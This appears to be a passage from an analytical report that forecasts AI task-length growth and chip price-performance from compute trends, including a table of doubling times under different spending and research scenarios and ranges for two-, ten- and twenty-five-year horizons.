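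1. The length of task an AI can handle depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. In the long run, algorithms therefore improve in proportion to the growth of experimental compute.
3. Training and experimental compute grow at about the same rate.
4. Growth in task length is therefore proportional to growth in compute. If one halves, so does the other.

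Whitfill and colleagues checked the first step on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use the same algorithms. Task length rose with training compute roughly as a power law, though it showed signs of levelling off at the highest levels of compute. They called the evidence limited because it covers only two families.

In a forecast based on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, AI that can do month-long tasks at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If the levelling off is real, delays get longer, with the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rising from two years to seven.

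These forecasts assume that computing operations per dollar will keep improving at their 2018–2025 rate. But a slowdown in spending could also slow chip research, which would add to the delay. The research equation gives a rough idea of how much. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and its models' task lengths had grown at nearly the same rate, so the growth of compute can stand in for the growth of task length:

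| Situation | Time for task length to double |
|---|---|
| Past trend | 7 months |
| Spending flat, price-performance still growing 49% a year | 21 months |
| Ten years of flat research, λ = 0.14 | 23 months |
| Ten years of flat research, λ = 0.4 | 27 months |
| Ten years of flat research, λ = 1 | 35 months |

The end of spending growth causes most of the slowdown. The choice of λ also matters, but mostly later. For forecasting AI in the early 2030s, knowing how long companies will keep raising their budgets is more useful than knowing exactly how chip research responds to spending.

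The model assumes that compute is the main limit on research, which rules out AI greatly speeding up its own development through better software. When human researchers are added to the model, halving compute growth still slows task length growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. But if AI systems can improve algorithms without much more compute, the delays could be far shorter and hardware prices would matter less.

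### Two, ten and twenty-five years

For a two-year forecast, a simple price trend is the best guide. Companies have already designed most of the chips they will sell in that time, so λ hardly matters. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, it rises 2.2-fold in two years. Farmer and Lafond's model, applied to transistor costs, implies that a two-year forecast is typically off by a factor of about 1.5, so two thirds of outcomes should fall between 1.5-fold and 3.3-fold. The range should not be narrower, because AI chips' performance per dollar recently stayed almost flat for more than a year. A forecast of total computing power should also count the factories and data centres under construction. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and the largest data centres take two to five years.

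A ten-year forecast should state what will happen to research effort. A λ of 0.4 is a sensible central value. Firms can train new specialists within ten years, so the extra penalty in GATE's 0.14 should partly fade, and the faster progress of the 1990s suggests a value nearer 0.5. With λ at 0.4, flat effort gives a gain of about 35-fold, and effort that grows at its historical rate gives 54-fold. The calculation is worth repeating with λ at 0.14 and at 1. The typical ten-year error for transistors is a factor of 3.2. Widening this to 3.5 to allow for some doubt about λ gives a range of 10-fold to 120-fold with flat effort.

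Over 25 years, the growing-budget view is the safer starting point, because a shortage of researchers or a temporary glut has time to pass, while difficulty keeps rising. With λ = 1, flat effort gives a gain of about 340-fold, and effort growth of 4% a year gives about 3,000-fold. A middle estimate is 1,000-fold. Past errors alone would justify a range of about a factor of nine in each direction, but given the uncertainty about factory costs and physical limits, a factor of 20 seems more reasonable. That gives a range of 50-fold to 20,000-fold.

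These ranges apply if people still do most of the chip research. Someone who expects AI to take over that work should make a separate forecast, with a date for the change and a limit on how fast factories can test new ideas. Widening the ranges instead would hide both assumptions.
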